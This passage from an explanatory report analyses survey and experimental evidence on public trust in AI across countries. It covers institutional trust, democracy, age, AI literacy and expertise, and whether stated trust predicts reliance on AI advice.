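The new ranking was very similar to the original, with a correlation of 0.97, but 62 of the 68 countries changed place, by a median of three places and a maximum of 15. Most of this movement came from dropping half the questions, since just as many countries moved when Yang and Ma dropped the same questions without using alignment. Alignment itself moved 36 countries, by a median of one place. In this case, failing the test for scalar invariance did not mean that the broad order was wrong. A questionnaire about AI may do worse, since people disagree about what AI is.

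Researchers also disagree about how much the test matters. Yang and Ma cite Welzel and colleagues, who argued in 2023 that comparisons can be valid without full invariance. Meuleman and colleagues replied that real differences between countries are hard to separate from differences in measurement without full invariance.

### Which comparisons hold up

Comparisons within a country are the safest, because a national habit of agreeing affects both of the answers being compared. The finding of higher trust in healthcare AI, for example, doesn't depend on Indians and Finns using the scale in the same way. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a similarly consistent pattern from a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI. In every country, people gave the least support to fully autonomous lethal force.

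Response style can still distort relationships between answers within a country. Jungherr and colleagues expected people who saw more risk in AI to support its military use less, but those people supported it more. The researchers suggest that some people may see military AI as a strategic necessity. A tendency to give high ratings to everything could also produce this result.

Comparing a country's answers over time is also fairly safe if the survey method stays the same. The method stayed the same for the fall in willingness to rely on AI in Japan between 2022 and 2024, but it probably changed for India's rise in the Ipsos figures.

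Large gaps between countries probably reflect real differences in trust. Nigeria and Finland are 2.1 points apart on the Melbourne team's seven-point scale, three times the false gap in the example above. Norway and Finland are 1.2 points apart, and both samples came from online panels in rich countries. Graduates made up 61% of the Norwegian sample and 35% of the Finnish one. But even if graduates were 20 percentage points more likely than others to trust AI, that would explain only about five percentage points of the gap in the share of people who trust AI, which is more than 20. The average gap between emerging and advanced economies is probably real too, but panel bias and response style make its size uncertain.

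Small differences and exact rankings are much less reliable. Eleven of the 47 countries, including Argentina, Israel, Switzerland, Mexico and Spain, have average trust scores between 4.1 and 4.3. A shift of 0.2 in how people use the scale could move a country from the bottom of this group to the top. If a regulator required longer forced pauses in countries that scored above 4.2, whether the rule applied to one of these countries could depend on how people there answer surveys.

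## Institutional trust and trust in AI

Few people can test how accurate an AI system is, but most have some opinion of the companies that build AI and the governments that regulate it, and they may rely on that opinion instead. For example, a patient who can't assess a diagnostic program can still ask whether the hospital would buy a bad one. If many people reason this way, differences in institutional trust could explain some of the large gaps in trust in AI between countries. Institutional trust here means confidence in the governments, regulators, companies and professions behind a system.

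*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviews 251 studies of public attitudes and reports that institutional trust can act as a proxy for confidence in AI. It suggests that trust in a diagnostic system may come partly from trust in the health system that uses it, which would fit the relatively high trust in healthcare AI in the Melbourne survey.

Distrust of institutions might also raise trust in AI. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) distinguishes two routes to welcoming AI: trusting institutions to govern it ("stewardship") and distrusting the humans who would otherwise decide ("substitution"). Someone who expects officials to take bribes might prefer that software decide on a building permit. The paper cites evidence of substitution from content moderation, where Molina and Sundar (2024) found that distrust of humans can increase trust in AI.

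### The Melbourne model

The best-known evidence for the stewardship route comes from Gillespie and colleagues. They used structural equation modelling, which estimates several relationships at once, to compare four possible influences on trust in AI across all 47 countries.

| Factor | What it covers | Coefficient for trust |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional | Adequacy of AI laws and safeguards; confidence in organisations that develop and use AI | 0.62 |
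| Benefits | Benefits that people expect from AI | 0.23 |
| Knowledge | AI literacy and training | 0.11 |
| Risks | Concern about harm from AI | −0.08 |

A larger coefficient means a stronger association with trust after allowing for the other factors. The institutional coefficient is nearly three times the next largest, and the model explains 79% of the variation in trust.

However, the institutional questions are only about how institutions handle AI. Four are about whether AI regulation is adequate, whether the law helps to make AI safe, whether there is enough governance to protect against problems, and whether there are "enough safeguards to make me feel comfortable" with AI. Another measures people's confidence in universities, healthcare institutions, technology companies, other businesses and the government to develop and use AI in the public's interest.

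Some of these questions come close to measuring trust in AI itself, since someone who feels comfortable with AI because of its safeguards has more or less said that they trust it. The model's measure of trust also includes beliefs about whether AI systems are safe and secure, so the model partly uses the belief that the law makes AI safe to predict the belief that AI is safe. People who tend to agree with survey statements would also score higher on both measures, and because the countries are pooled, national differences in this tendency can add to the association. The coefficient of 0.62 therefore probably overstates the role of institutions.

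Flanders and Nungsari's results also support this. They analysed World Values Survey answers from 40,960 people in 24 countries, using characteristics unrelated to AI to predict whether people think AI is good or bad for humanity. The strongest predictor was general optimism about science and technology, which was among the leading predictors in every country. Some forms of trust also predicted these views, but which ones varied between countries. Thinking that AI is good for humanity differs from being willing to rely on it, so the two studies don't contradict each other. Still, trust in institutions is a less prominent predictor when the questions about institutions don't mention AI.

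The direction of influence is also unclear, because Gillespie and colleagues measured everything at the same time. They call the four factors "drivers" of trust, but warn in their notes on method that causality "cannot and should not be inferred". People who like AI may assume that somebody is regulating it properly. Pew Research Center found that in 19 of 25 countries, people who were more excited than concerned about AI were more likely to trust their country to regulate it than people who were more concerned than excited. In Greece, the figures were 51% and 16%.

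Changes over time don't support a simple causal link between confidence in safeguards and trust in AI either. Willingness to rely on AI fell in the Melbourne team's repeat surveys between 2022 and 2024, but the average rating of laws and safeguards stayed at 4.0 out of 7. In Japan, where willingness fell sharply, the rating of safeguards rose slightly, from 3.3 to 3.5. In South Korea, the rating rose from 3.4 to 4.0, but willingness didn't change. Confidence in safeguards may still affect trust, but something else must have caused the decline. One possible cause is a change in confidence in the companies, which the published comparison of the two years doesn't include.

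### Denmark and Romania

If general confidence in institutions carried over to AI, Danes should trust AI much more than Romanians do. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust?* (Lucau, George-Voicu and Christensen, 2026) tested this by combining the Melbourne data with the European Commission's Eurobarometer surveys.

| Measure | Denmark | Romania |
|---|---|---|
| Tend to trust the national government | 59% | 31% |
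| Tend to trust the national parliament | 67% | 25% |
| Tend to trust the legal system | 90% | 45% |
| Average trust in AI (out of 7) | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Willing to trust AI | 41% | 45% |
| Consider AI laws and safeguards adequate | 36% | 47% |
| Confident in the government's use of AI (approximate) | 71% | 43% |

Danes trust the three institutions more than Romanians do, by 28 to 45 points, but they don't trust AI more. The institutional figures come from spring 2026 and the AI figures from about 18 months earlier. This difference in timing hardly matters, because Denmark led by at least 25 points on trust in government in each of four surveys from 2023 to 2026. Romania's small lead on trust in AI may only reflect a difference in education between the samples, since 56% of the Romanian respondents had degrees, compared with 45% of the Danish ones. Correcting for this would probably bring the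 two countries level, not put Denmark far ahead.

In a 2024 Eurobarometer survey, however, 86% of Danes had a positive view of robots and AI at work, compared with 55% of Romanians. The question covered factory robots as well as software, and people can approve of a machine without being willing to act on its advice.

The Melbourne model's institutional factor combines two measures. Romanians think better of the safeguards around AI, while Danes have more confidence in their government's use of it. This makes sense if people judge the particular institution behind a system. An American company built ChatGPT, so a Romanian who distrusts politicians has no obvious reason to distrust it. Another possible explanation is that Romanians see AI as a substitute for officials they distrust, but none of these surveys asked them whether they would prefer AI to officials.

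Opinions of AI safeguards fit better with the large gap in trust between Norway and Finland. In the Melbourne survey, 51% of Norwegians considered AI laws and safeguards adequate, compared with 23% of Finns. Stricter law in Norway can't explain this difference, because the European Union's AI Act had entered into force in Finland, although most of its rules did not yet apply, and it did not cover Norway, which is outside the EU. Finns may have had higher standards, since 86% said AI needs regulation, the largest share in any of the 47 countries.

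### Democracy and trust in AI

Trust in AI tends to be lower in more democratic countries. *Democracy and AI Acceptance* (Kiss and Rosa-García, 2025) compared the 47 national averages in the Melbourne data with the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, which scores countries from 0 to 10 on matters such as elections and civil liberties. On its own, the index accounts for 47% of the variation in trust between countries. Countries that score five points higher on the index average 0.9 points lower on the seven-point trust scale.

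When Kiss and Rosa-García control for national income, age, sex, education and AI literacy, the 0.9-point difference shrinks to about 0.2 and is no longer statistically significant. The margin of error runs from about 0.5 points lower to 0.1 points higher. With all the controls, democracy is still significantly and negatively associated with people's acceptance of AI and their belief that AI is trustworthy. But 11 explanatory variables are a lot for 47 countries, so the data can't separate their effects well.

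The relationship persists without China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt, so these four unusual countries don't explain it. It also appears with two other democracy indices, and with scores from 2017, before the AI boom could have affected them. Taking democracy into account reduces the gap between emerging and advanced economies by 35–40%.

Kiss and Rosa-García offer several explanations. People who live with opaque government decisions may get used to them and mind an opaque algorithm less. They may have grown up deferring to authority, or may defend the system they live under and extend the same tolerance to AI. National averages can't distinguish between these explanations or rule out survey bias. For example, online panels may reach mostly educated, urban people in less democratic countries, or respondents may think it unwise to criticise a technology that their government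 promotes.

The evidence is weaker within Europe. *European reactions to AI in full and flawed democracies* (Pham, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) studied 4,004 people. According to Kiss and Rosa-García's summary, people in flawed democracies trusted government bodies more and were more positive about AI overall than people in full democracies, but the two groups did not differ in their trust in specific AI applications.

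These findings are compatible with an explanation based on people's confidence in institutions, but not with one based on the quality of those institutions. People can be very confident in a government that they cannot vote out. Around two thirds of respondents in China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt considered AI laws and safeguards adequate, compared with 26% in Sweden.

### Why individuals and countries can show opposite patterns

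It is tempting to conclude from Denmark and Romania that people who distrust institutions trust AI just as much as other people do. That would be an example of the ecological fallacy, which is to infer a relationship among individuals from a relationship among groups. The two can differ, or even be opposites, as in this invented example with three people in each country:

| Country | Trust in institutions | Trust in AI | Average trust in institutions | Average trust in AI |
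|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 5, 6 | 3.0, 3.5, 4.0 | 5 | 3.5 |
| B | 2, 3, 4 | 3.5, 4.0, 4.5 | 3 | 4.0 |

Within each country, people with one more point of trust in institutions have half a point more trust in AI. But country A has higher average trust in institutions than country B and lower average trust in AI. Another factor, such as greater expected benefits, raises trust in AI by 1.5 points for everyone in country B, which outweighs the effect of lower trust in institutions.

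Denmark and Romania could be like countries A and B. Lucau and colleagues therefore limit their conclusions to Danes and Romanians as groups, and they found no Romanian study that examined the link among individuals. The same caution applies to democracy, because a national average can't show whether the people who trust AI under an authoritarian government are its supporters or its critics.

Even if people with more confidence in institutions trust AI more, a country with high average confidence in institutions need not have high trust in AI. The Melbourne model pools all respondents, so it mixes differences between people with differences between countries. Estimating the model separately in each country would show whether confidence in institutions is linked to trust in AI among Danes and among Romanians.

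### Whom people trust to regulate AI

Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries shows how much opinions of regulators depend on politics. A median of 55% of adults trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, with national figures from 22% in Greece to 89% in India. The median was 53% for the European Union, 37% for the United States and 27% for China.

In most of the countries, supporters of the governing party were more likely than others to trust their country to regulate AI. In the United States, 54% of Republicans and people who lean Republican did, compared with 36% of Democrats and people who lean Democratic. Pew asked the question in March 2025, two months after a Republican president took office.

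Trust in foreign and international regulators follows a similar pattern. Among Poles with a favourable view of the European Union, 61% trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 17% of those with an unfavourable view. Among Turks, the corresponding figures for the United States were 57% and 12%. In Germany, 43% of people who like the right-wing populist party Alternative for Germany trusted the European Union to regulate AI, compared with 78% of those who don't.

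All Poles live under the same EU rules, so different rules can't explain the 44-point gap between them. Some of the gap may reflect different ideas of what effective regulation should achieve. But few respondents are likely to have studied how the EU regulates AI, and most probably based their answers on their general opinion of the EU.

### Borrowed trust and accuracy

When people trust an AI system because they trust an institution, their trust depends on the institution's reputation, which may have little to do with how often the system is right. *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage* (Huang, Jia and Pan, 2026), for example, surveyed 405 Chinese users who had recently used both Chinese and foreign AI products, and compared their trust in DeepSeek, a Chinese model, with their trust in ChatGPT. DeepSeek's advantage was stronger among people with more trust in institutions, who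 felt more warmly towards DeepSeek and judged its competence more favourably relative to ChatGPT's.

A model's accuracy doesn't depend on what its user thinks of the government, so unless the two groups used the models for different tasks, at least one group misjudged how DeepSeek compares with ChatGPT. The respondents were mostly young, and many were students, so the effect may be larger or smaller among other Chinese users.

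A defender of trust borrowed from regulators could reply that a good regulator's approval is real evidence of safety. Airline passengers can't inspect an engine, but they have good reason to board the plane because somebody competent has inspected it. The same could be true of AI. Suppose that 60 of every 100 AI systems that companies want to sell are accurate enough for their purpose. If a strict regulator approves 90% of the accurate systems and 20% of the others, it approves 54 accurate systems and 8 inaccurate ones, so an approved system has an 87% chance of being accurate enough. If a lax regulator approves 90% of the accurate systems and 80% of the others, it approves 54 accurate systems and 32 inaccurate ones, so approval raises the chance only from 60% to 63%.

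The reply is therefore correct when regulators test systems for accuracy and reject the bad ones, and when the public can tell a strict regulator from a lax one. The second condition looks doubtful. In the Melbourne survey, 83% of people did not know of any law, regulation or government policy on AI in their country, yet 43% considered the laws and safeguards adequate. At least 26% must have approved of the safeguards without knowing of any. They may have picked up a sound impression from better-informed people, such as doctors, journalists or colleagues, as airline passengers do. But supporters and opponents of the governing party differ widely in their opinions of the same regulator, and they would differ less if most people's impressions were sound.

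Even a strict regulator can only certify a system as a whole, so its approval doesn't help users tell which answers are wrong. Confidence in the regulator may therefore make people accept more answers, both right and wrong. If accepting a wrong answer is as harmful as rejecting a right one, this does more good than harm when nine answers in ten are right, but not when only half are.

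## Age, AI literacy and professional expertise

Trust in AI also differs between people in the same country. A designer might use age, knowledge of AI or profession to decide which users need stronger safeguards against accepting wrong answers. This would work only if at least one of these traits predicts overreliance. Most of the evidence is about other things, such as how people feel about AI, how often they use it, or how often they follow its advice, whether right or wrong.

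### Age and stated attitudes

Young adults can look more or less trusting of AI than older adults, depending on the question. In Ipsos' 2026 survey, under-35s were both the age group most excited about AI (56%) and the most nervous about it (52%). If the same people answered both questions, at least 8% of under-35s felt both ways.

In the United States, the gap in concern about AI between the youngest and oldest adults has nearly closed. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults and earlier answers to the same question. The table shows the share who feel more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life.

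| Age | 2021 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 42% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 59% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 61% | 59% |

In 2023, the oldest group was 19 points more concerned about AI than the youngest. By 2026, the difference was four points, and people aged 50 to 64 had become the least concerned. Concern is not the same as distrust, but a safeguard based on the 2023 age differences would have been out of date within three years.

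Whether younger or older people trust AI more also depends on the technology. *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* lists earlier studies with conflicting results. People aged 13 to 24 trusted voice assistants such as Siri more than people aged 40 to 60 did, and younger adults were more comfortable with chatbots storing their personal data. But younger adults had less trust in self-driving cars, a virtual clinician and a customer service chatbot. In another study, college-age adults used generative AI more than their teachers did, and the teachers were more likely to say that they would check its facts. The teachers' job may explain this as well as their age, because checking facts is part of their work.

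### Age and use without trust

Some people use AI a lot without trusting it much, and this may be more common among people who are middle-aged or older. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,343 people in the United States and six European countries who already used chatbots for emotional support, such as managing stress. Participants reported how much they trusted the chatbot, how much they benefited from it and how often they used it.

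Among people aged 35 to 44, each additional point of trust was associated with about 0.7 points more use, after controlling for perceived benefits. The figure was 0.4 among people aged 18 to 34. Among those aged 45 and over, it was below 0.2 and not statistically significant, while perceived benefits predicted use much more strongly than in the younger groups. People without a college degree showed the same pattern as people aged 45 and over.

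Amat-Lefort and colleagues conclude that older adults adopt the technology for its practical value, such as its availability at any hour, rather than because they trust it. This may be too strong. Only 71 of the respondents were 65 or over, so the "older" group was mostly middle-aged. Respondents' answers about trust and perceived benefits also overlapped heavily, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate. The analysis covers only users, so it leaves out anyone who stayed away because of distrust.

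If the finding holds, a questionnaire about trust would be a poor way to identify the heaviest users over 45. The survey measured how often people use a chatbot but not what they do with its answers, so it does not show whether these users accept bad advice.

### Age and following advice

Three experiments on following advice produced conflicting results about age. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026) found that older adults in Japan yielded to AI more readily than younger ones. The participants, 56 students aged 19 to 28 and 74 adults aged 65 to 83, considered two moral dilemmas. In one, pulling a switch would divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five. In the other, the only way to save the five was to push a man off a footbridge. Participants rated whether the act was appropriate, read an argument for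 the opposite view written by ChatGPT, and then rated the act again.

About a third of participants reversed their judgement (32% in the switch dilemma and 37% in the footbridge dilemma). Older adults changed their ratings more than younger adults in the switch dilemma. In the footbridge dilemma, older adults with lower cognitive test scores were more likely to side with the AI. Older adults also tended to reverse their judgements more often overall, but the study was too small to measure this well. By the study's own estimate, it could reliably detect only a difference about as large as 50% versus 78%.

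These dilemmas have no agreed answer, so changing one's mind about them is not overreliance. The experiment also didn't compare ChatGPT's arguments with a person's, so older participants may be more open to objections from anyone.

Differences in experience may also explain the age difference. In the Japanese study, 84% of the younger participants had used a large language model before, compared with 12% of the older ones. That leaves about nine younger people without experience and nine older people with it, far too few to separate the effects of age and inexperience. Prior use did not predict who reversed their judgement, but because age and experience overlapped so much, the study could easily have missed an effect. This matters for safeguards because the age difference should shrink as older people get used to chatbots if inexperience is the cause, but may not if the cause is a decline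 in memory or reasoning.

*Algorithm, expert, or both?* reports the opposite result: older participants were less likely to follow an AI's advice. The likelihood fell by 0.36 percentage points with each year of age, so a 70-year-old would be about 14 points less likely to follow the advice than a 30-year-old. This figure covers good and bad advice together, so older participants may have avoided more bad advice, missed more good advice, or both.

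The largest of the three experiments, Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), tested about 9,000 adults aged 18 to 93 in nine countries and found almost no effect of age. Each additional year of age changed the chance that people would switch their answer after AI advice by less than 0.05 percentage points, or less than 2.5 points over 50 years.

None of these results shows that older adults accept more wrong answers than younger adults do. MIT AgeLab's *When the Chatbot Becomes the Doctor* lists the role of age in calibrated trust as an open research question for medical AI, which a growing number of older people use.

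### Tested AI literacy

AI literacy is knowledge of how AI works and fails. Researchers either test it or ask people to rate their own, and the choice of method can reverse a study's result.

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports that between 64% and 74% of people in each of several groups expected those who know more about AI to want to use it more. All 36 executives surveyed at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at customers who knew more about AI.

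By contrast, seven studies by Tully and colleagues found that people who knew less about AI tended to be more receptive to using it. Most of the studies measured knowledge with a test of 17 or 25 questions. Students with lower scores were more inclined to use AI for their assignments. In other samples, people with lower scores used AI tools more often or more strongly preferred AI over a human for various tasks.

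Their explanation is that AI seems magical to people who don't know how it works. For example, predicting whether a joke is funny seems to require a sense of humour. Someone who knows that software can do it by matching patterns feels less awe and is less keen to use AI. The last of the seven studies tested this by varying the tasks. People with lower AI literacy were more receptive to AI when the tasks seemed to need human qualities, while people with higher literacy were more receptive when they didn't.

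People with lower AI literacy generally thought AI less capable and less ethical than more literate people did, and they feared it more. Receptivity in this sense is therefore quite different from trust. It also differs from overreliance, since someone delighted by a chatbot may still check what it writes.

### A reanalysis by type of tool

The link between low AI literacy and use is weaker for the tools that matter most here. *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (Inouzhe Valdes, 2026) reanalyses the one study of the seven that asked about past use of real products. In that study, 401 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, reported how often in the previous six months they had used five kinds of AI tool: writing assistants such as ChatGPT, image generators, productivity tools, design services and health apps. Tully and colleagues averaged the five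 answers into one score.

The average combines tools with very different rates of use. About two thirds of participants had used a writing assistant, but for each of the other tools, between 65% and 78% had never used it. Inouzhe Valdes therefore analysed writing assistants separately, controlling for age, income, gender, general knowledge and desire for autonomy. Literacy did not significantly predict how often people used writing assistants. For the other tools, a literacy score one standard deviation higher was associated with 32% lower odds of ever having used them.

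| Literacy score | Never used a writing assistant (predicted) | Never used a given non-text tool (predicted) |
|---|---|---|
| Two standard deviations below average | 27% | 50% |
| Two standard deviations above average | 35% | 82% |

The result for writing assistants depends on the controls. When Inouzhe Valdes used the original study's controls, which include people's readiness to adopt new technology but not their age or income, lower AI literacy significantly predicted more frequent use of writing assistants. This suggests that the link is weaker and less consistent for text tools rather than absent.

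Careless answers could also explain part of this pattern. Someone who clicks at random will do badly on a literacy test and, because only one of the five answers about use is "never", will have an 80% chance of reporting some use of each tool. This is far above the true rate for tools that few people have tried, but not far above the rate for writing assistants. Even a few careless participants would therefore make low literacy seem to go with use of the rarer tools.

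### Why the Melbourne survey finds the opposite

In the Melbourne survey, people with higher AI literacy trusted AI slightly more. This link arises partly because the survey largely asked people to rate their own literacy. Tully and colleagues point out that most existing measures also rely on self-ratings, so they measure whether people believe they know a lot about technology. Using AI every day may make people both feel knowledgeable about it and trust it. People who tend to give high ratings will also score high on both literacy and trust.

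The two studies also measured different outcomes. The Melbourne measure of trust includes beliefs about whether AI works well and is safe. Someone can hold those beliefs and still not want to use AI for a particular task, as when a software engineer thinks highly of a chatbot's abilities but doesn't want it to write a wedding speech. Tully and colleagues found that people who did better on their literacy tests generally considered AI more capable and more ethical, so even a survey that tested literacy might find that people with higher scores trust AI more.

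High self-rated AI literacy may come with overconfidence. In *AI Makes You Smarter, but None the Wiser*, Fernandes and colleagues had 246 people use AI to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. On average, participants overestimated their scores by about four problems, and those who rated their AI literacy higher overestimated by more. This could be due to real knowledge of AI or only a belief in having it. People who overestimate their results have less reason to check them, but overestimating a score is different from accepting a wrong answer.

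### A little knowledge of AI

Horowitz and Kahn's experiment comes closer to measuring reliance, although it dates from the early months of ChatGPT. Participants from countries including China, Sweden and the United States had to decide whether a plane belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They practised on five planes and learned how well they had done, then identified ten more, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, after they answered, an AI or a human analyst made a recommendation, which could be wrong, and they could change their answer.

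Horowitz and Kahn predicted that people with no background in AI would be averse to it, people with a little would rely on it too much, and people with a lot would rely on it about as much as they should. They expected the overreliance because beginners often overestimate what they know. They measured background with an index. Experience, such as programming or using AI applications, and familiarity, such as having heard about AI from friends or the news, each counted for two fifths, and a two-question quiz counted for one fifth.

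| Measure of background | Switched at lowest level | Switched at peak | Switched at highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall index | 20% | 25% | 16% |
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Quiz knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |

The model's estimates of how often people switched their answer after AI advice rise and then fall, as predicted, but the differences are modest, and the fall is less certain than the rise. Only 25 of 9,016 people got both quiz questions completely right. On the overall index, which runs from 0 to 1, the average score was 0.23 and the highest was 0.86. The published coefficients give a switching rate of 16% only for a score of 1, which nobody had. For a score of 0.86, they give about 20%, the same as for people with no background.

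It is also unclear which level of knowledge is riskiest. Switching peaked among people with about average scores in the raw data, but the statistical model puts the peak at a score of about 0.42, which is higher than at least three quarters of participants had. A designer who wanted to give beginners extra warnings would warn quite different people depending on which peak they used.

A high rate of switching need not mean overreliance, because people can switch towards right advice as well as wrong. Among participants who had done badly during practice, Horowitz and Kahn compared switches that corrected a mistake with switches that introduced one. Corrections made up about half of these switches among people with the least background in AI and nearly 70% among people with the most. Knowledge of AI may therefore help people tell right advice from wrong, even if it has little effect on how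 often they take advice.

### Ability and accurate self-belief

Skill at the task also affects how people respond to advice. In Horowitz and Kahn's study, participants who identified none of the practice planes correctly switched their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who identified them all. This is sensible if people judge their own skill correctly, but many people misjudge it.

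In *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of such misjudgements. They showed 732 Americans 160 photographs of faces and asked how likely each person was to be over 21. 493 of the participants also saw an AI's estimate for half of the photographs. The AI was more accurate than about 94% of participants working alone, and participants knew that it was better than the average person but not as good as the best.

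The researchers measured each person's ability by the share of faces they judged correctly without help. They measured self-belief by comparing that share with the person's average confidence:

error in self-belief = |average confidence − share correct|

For example, someone who is 75% confident on average but judges 65% of the faces correctly has an error of ten points. About 80% of participants were overconfident, and confidence exceeded accuracy by 10.6 points on average.

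AI help raised accuracy by 6.9 points, from 65.5%, but the gain depended on both ability and self-belief. The regression implies these gains for people who are one standard deviation above or below average on each:

| | Accurate self-belief | Inaccurate self-belief |
|---|---|---|
| Low ability | 9.7 points | 7.0 points |
| High ability | 5.4 points | 2.7 points |

People who were bad at the task and knew it gained the most from the AI, because they had the most to learn and were willing to listen. Skilled people who misjudged their skill gained the least. But low-ability participants were among the worst judges of their own ability, so many of them missed part of the benefit.

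Caplin and colleagues also separated the photographs that the AI got right from those it got wrong. Less confident people lost more when the AI was wrong, which suggests overreliance, and more confident people lost more when it was right, which suggests underreliance. Underreliance was probably the bigger problem in this experiment, because 68% of the people with AI help would have done better by copying its answer every time. A safeguard that made everyone trust the AI less could easily have lowered their accuracy.

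### Professionals given wrong advice

Professionals should be harder to mislead in their own field, since they can often recognise a wrong answer. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested this on tutoring decisions, comparing tutors with ordinary participants recruited through Prolific. When people saw the AI's suggested label without an explanation, tutors were wrong on 66% of the questions the AI got wrong, compared with 75.5% for the other participants.

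Tutors also did better when the AI highlighted relevant text, with or without a written explanation. When it gave only a written explanation, the groups did not differ significantly. A fluent argument for a wrong answer may persuade an expert as easily as anyone else, but each group had only about 50 people, so the study could have missed a moderate difference.

These figures overstate overreliance in both groups, because people would have got some of the questions wrong without the AI. Participants who received no suggestions also made mistakes on these questions, though significantly fewer. Tutors still answered incorrectly about two thirds of the time when the AI was wrong, so their training gave them only limited protection.

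Research on medical decisions finds a similar advantage for experts. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, includes 13 studies that separated right from wrong advice. Wrong advice often made diagnoses less accurate, although people agreed with it less often than with right advice. Two of the studies found that experts were less likely to follow wrong advice, and another found the same for more self-confident people. This is limited evidence for exempting senior doctors from a safeguard.

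Experts can also fail to benefit from good advice. Caplin and colleagues describe an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues (2023) in which radiologists assessed chest X-rays with the help of an AI that was more accurate than about three quarters of them. The AI did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists used its predictions but combined them incorrectly with their own judgement. A warning about overtrust would not have corrected that mistake, and might have led them to give the AI's predictions too little weight.

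### Whether any of the three is a usable proxy

Age is not a usable proxy for overreliance among adults. Some of the experiments found that older people follow AI advice more often than younger people, while others found that they follow it less often or equally often. The experiments also don't report how often each age group accepts wrong advice. Laws that protect people by age may have other justifications.

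AI literacy is not a much better basis for deciding who needs extra protection against overtrust. Testing people's literacy would select different people than asking them to rate their own, and people who score higher on tests are more enthusiastic about AI for some kinds of task and less enthusiastic for others. There is promising evidence that a background in AI makes people more selective about trusting it, but this evidence comes from a single task that the participants were bad at.

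Professional expertise is the most useful of the three for deciding who gets a safeguard, because experts have accepted fewer wrong answers in several studies, but it is still a crude guide. Suppose that equal numbers of tutors and other people use the system in *AI Knows Best?*, and that only the others get a warning. Going by the results for the AI's label alone, tutors, who would see no warning, would account for 47% of the cases in which a user and the AI were both wrong. Also, if scores in each group follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen tutor would do worse than a randomly chosen non-tutor about 38% of the time.

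People's confidence in their own answer may predict reliance better than any of these categories. In the Japanese study, people who were less sure of their first judgement were more likely to reverse it, while their trust in AI made no significant difference. In *Algorithm, expert, or both?*, each additional point of confidence on a 100-point scale lowered the chance of changing an answer by 0.49 percentage points. A 30-point difference in confidence had about the same effect as a 41-year difference in age.

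Confidence changes from one question to the next. A nurse may be sure about a dose and unsure about a rash, so a safeguard based on confidence could not treat all nurses alike, or even treat one nurse the same way every time. It would also need to consider whether the confidence is justified, since unsure people are right to accept advice from a system that is more accurate than they are.

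## Whether stated trust predicts reliance

Surveys can show which countries most need safeguards against overreliance if people who say they trust AI also accept more of its mistakes. Experiments that record both opinions and behaviour offer only weak support for that link. In several, trust in an AI system differed or changed while people's behaviour stayed much the same.

### Following an adviser that people distrust

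One of the largest of these experiments, *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (Claessens and colleagues, 2026), studied how 6,896 people in 12 countries responded to moral advice from AI systems and from humans. People generally trusted the human advisers more, but they still moved their judgements towards the AI's advice. A review of research on trust in AI, *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026), adds that these participants updated their judgements similarly whether the advice came from an AI or a human.

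The kind of advice also mattered. Utilitarian advice recommends whatever has the best overall consequences, such as sacrificing one person to save five, while deontological advice follows duties and rules, such as a rule against killing. People preferred human advisers most strongly when the advice was utilitarian, and they moved furthest towards the AI when its advice was deontological. Stated trust therefore gave some indication of reliance, since the kind of AI advice that people trusted less also influenced them less.

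Other research on moral advice has similar results. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four studies with 2,604 people, who trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones. In four studies for a doctoral dissertation, Wolff found that AI and human advice changed people's moral decisions about equally. In the last study, people made a decision, received advice and then decided again. How helpful they found the advice predicted whether they changed their minds.

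One explanation is that people judge the advice separately from the adviser. Someone who distrusts AI may still recognise a good argument or a consideration they had missed, and could reasonably change their mind. But people may also be uncritical of advice that suits them. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion.

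Like the Japanese study of trolley dilemmas, these experiments cannot measure overreliance. Changing a rating on a questionnaire also has no consequences for the participant. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) found that neither AI nor human advice changed people's behaviour when they had a real incentive.

Most of these studies are also limited because they compare two advisers, while surveys compare populations. Finns and Nigerians might each shift their answers as far toward an AI's advice as toward a human's, but Nigerians might shift twice as far as Finns toward either. A study described by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute did compare populations. Participants from India trusted the abilities of human experts more, while those from OECD countries, which are mostly rich, trusted the abilities of AI more. Yet neither group showed much preference for advice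 from one over the other.

Everett and colleagues describe research showing the opposite mismatch, in which people said they trusted an AI system but didn't use it, perhaps because the technology made them anxious or the decision seemed too risky.

### After the AI makes mistakes

When an AI system makes mistakes, people may lose trust in it but keep using it much as before. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviews six studies of AI advice in risky or uncertain situations and concludes that lower reported trust does not consistently lead to a matching change in reliance.

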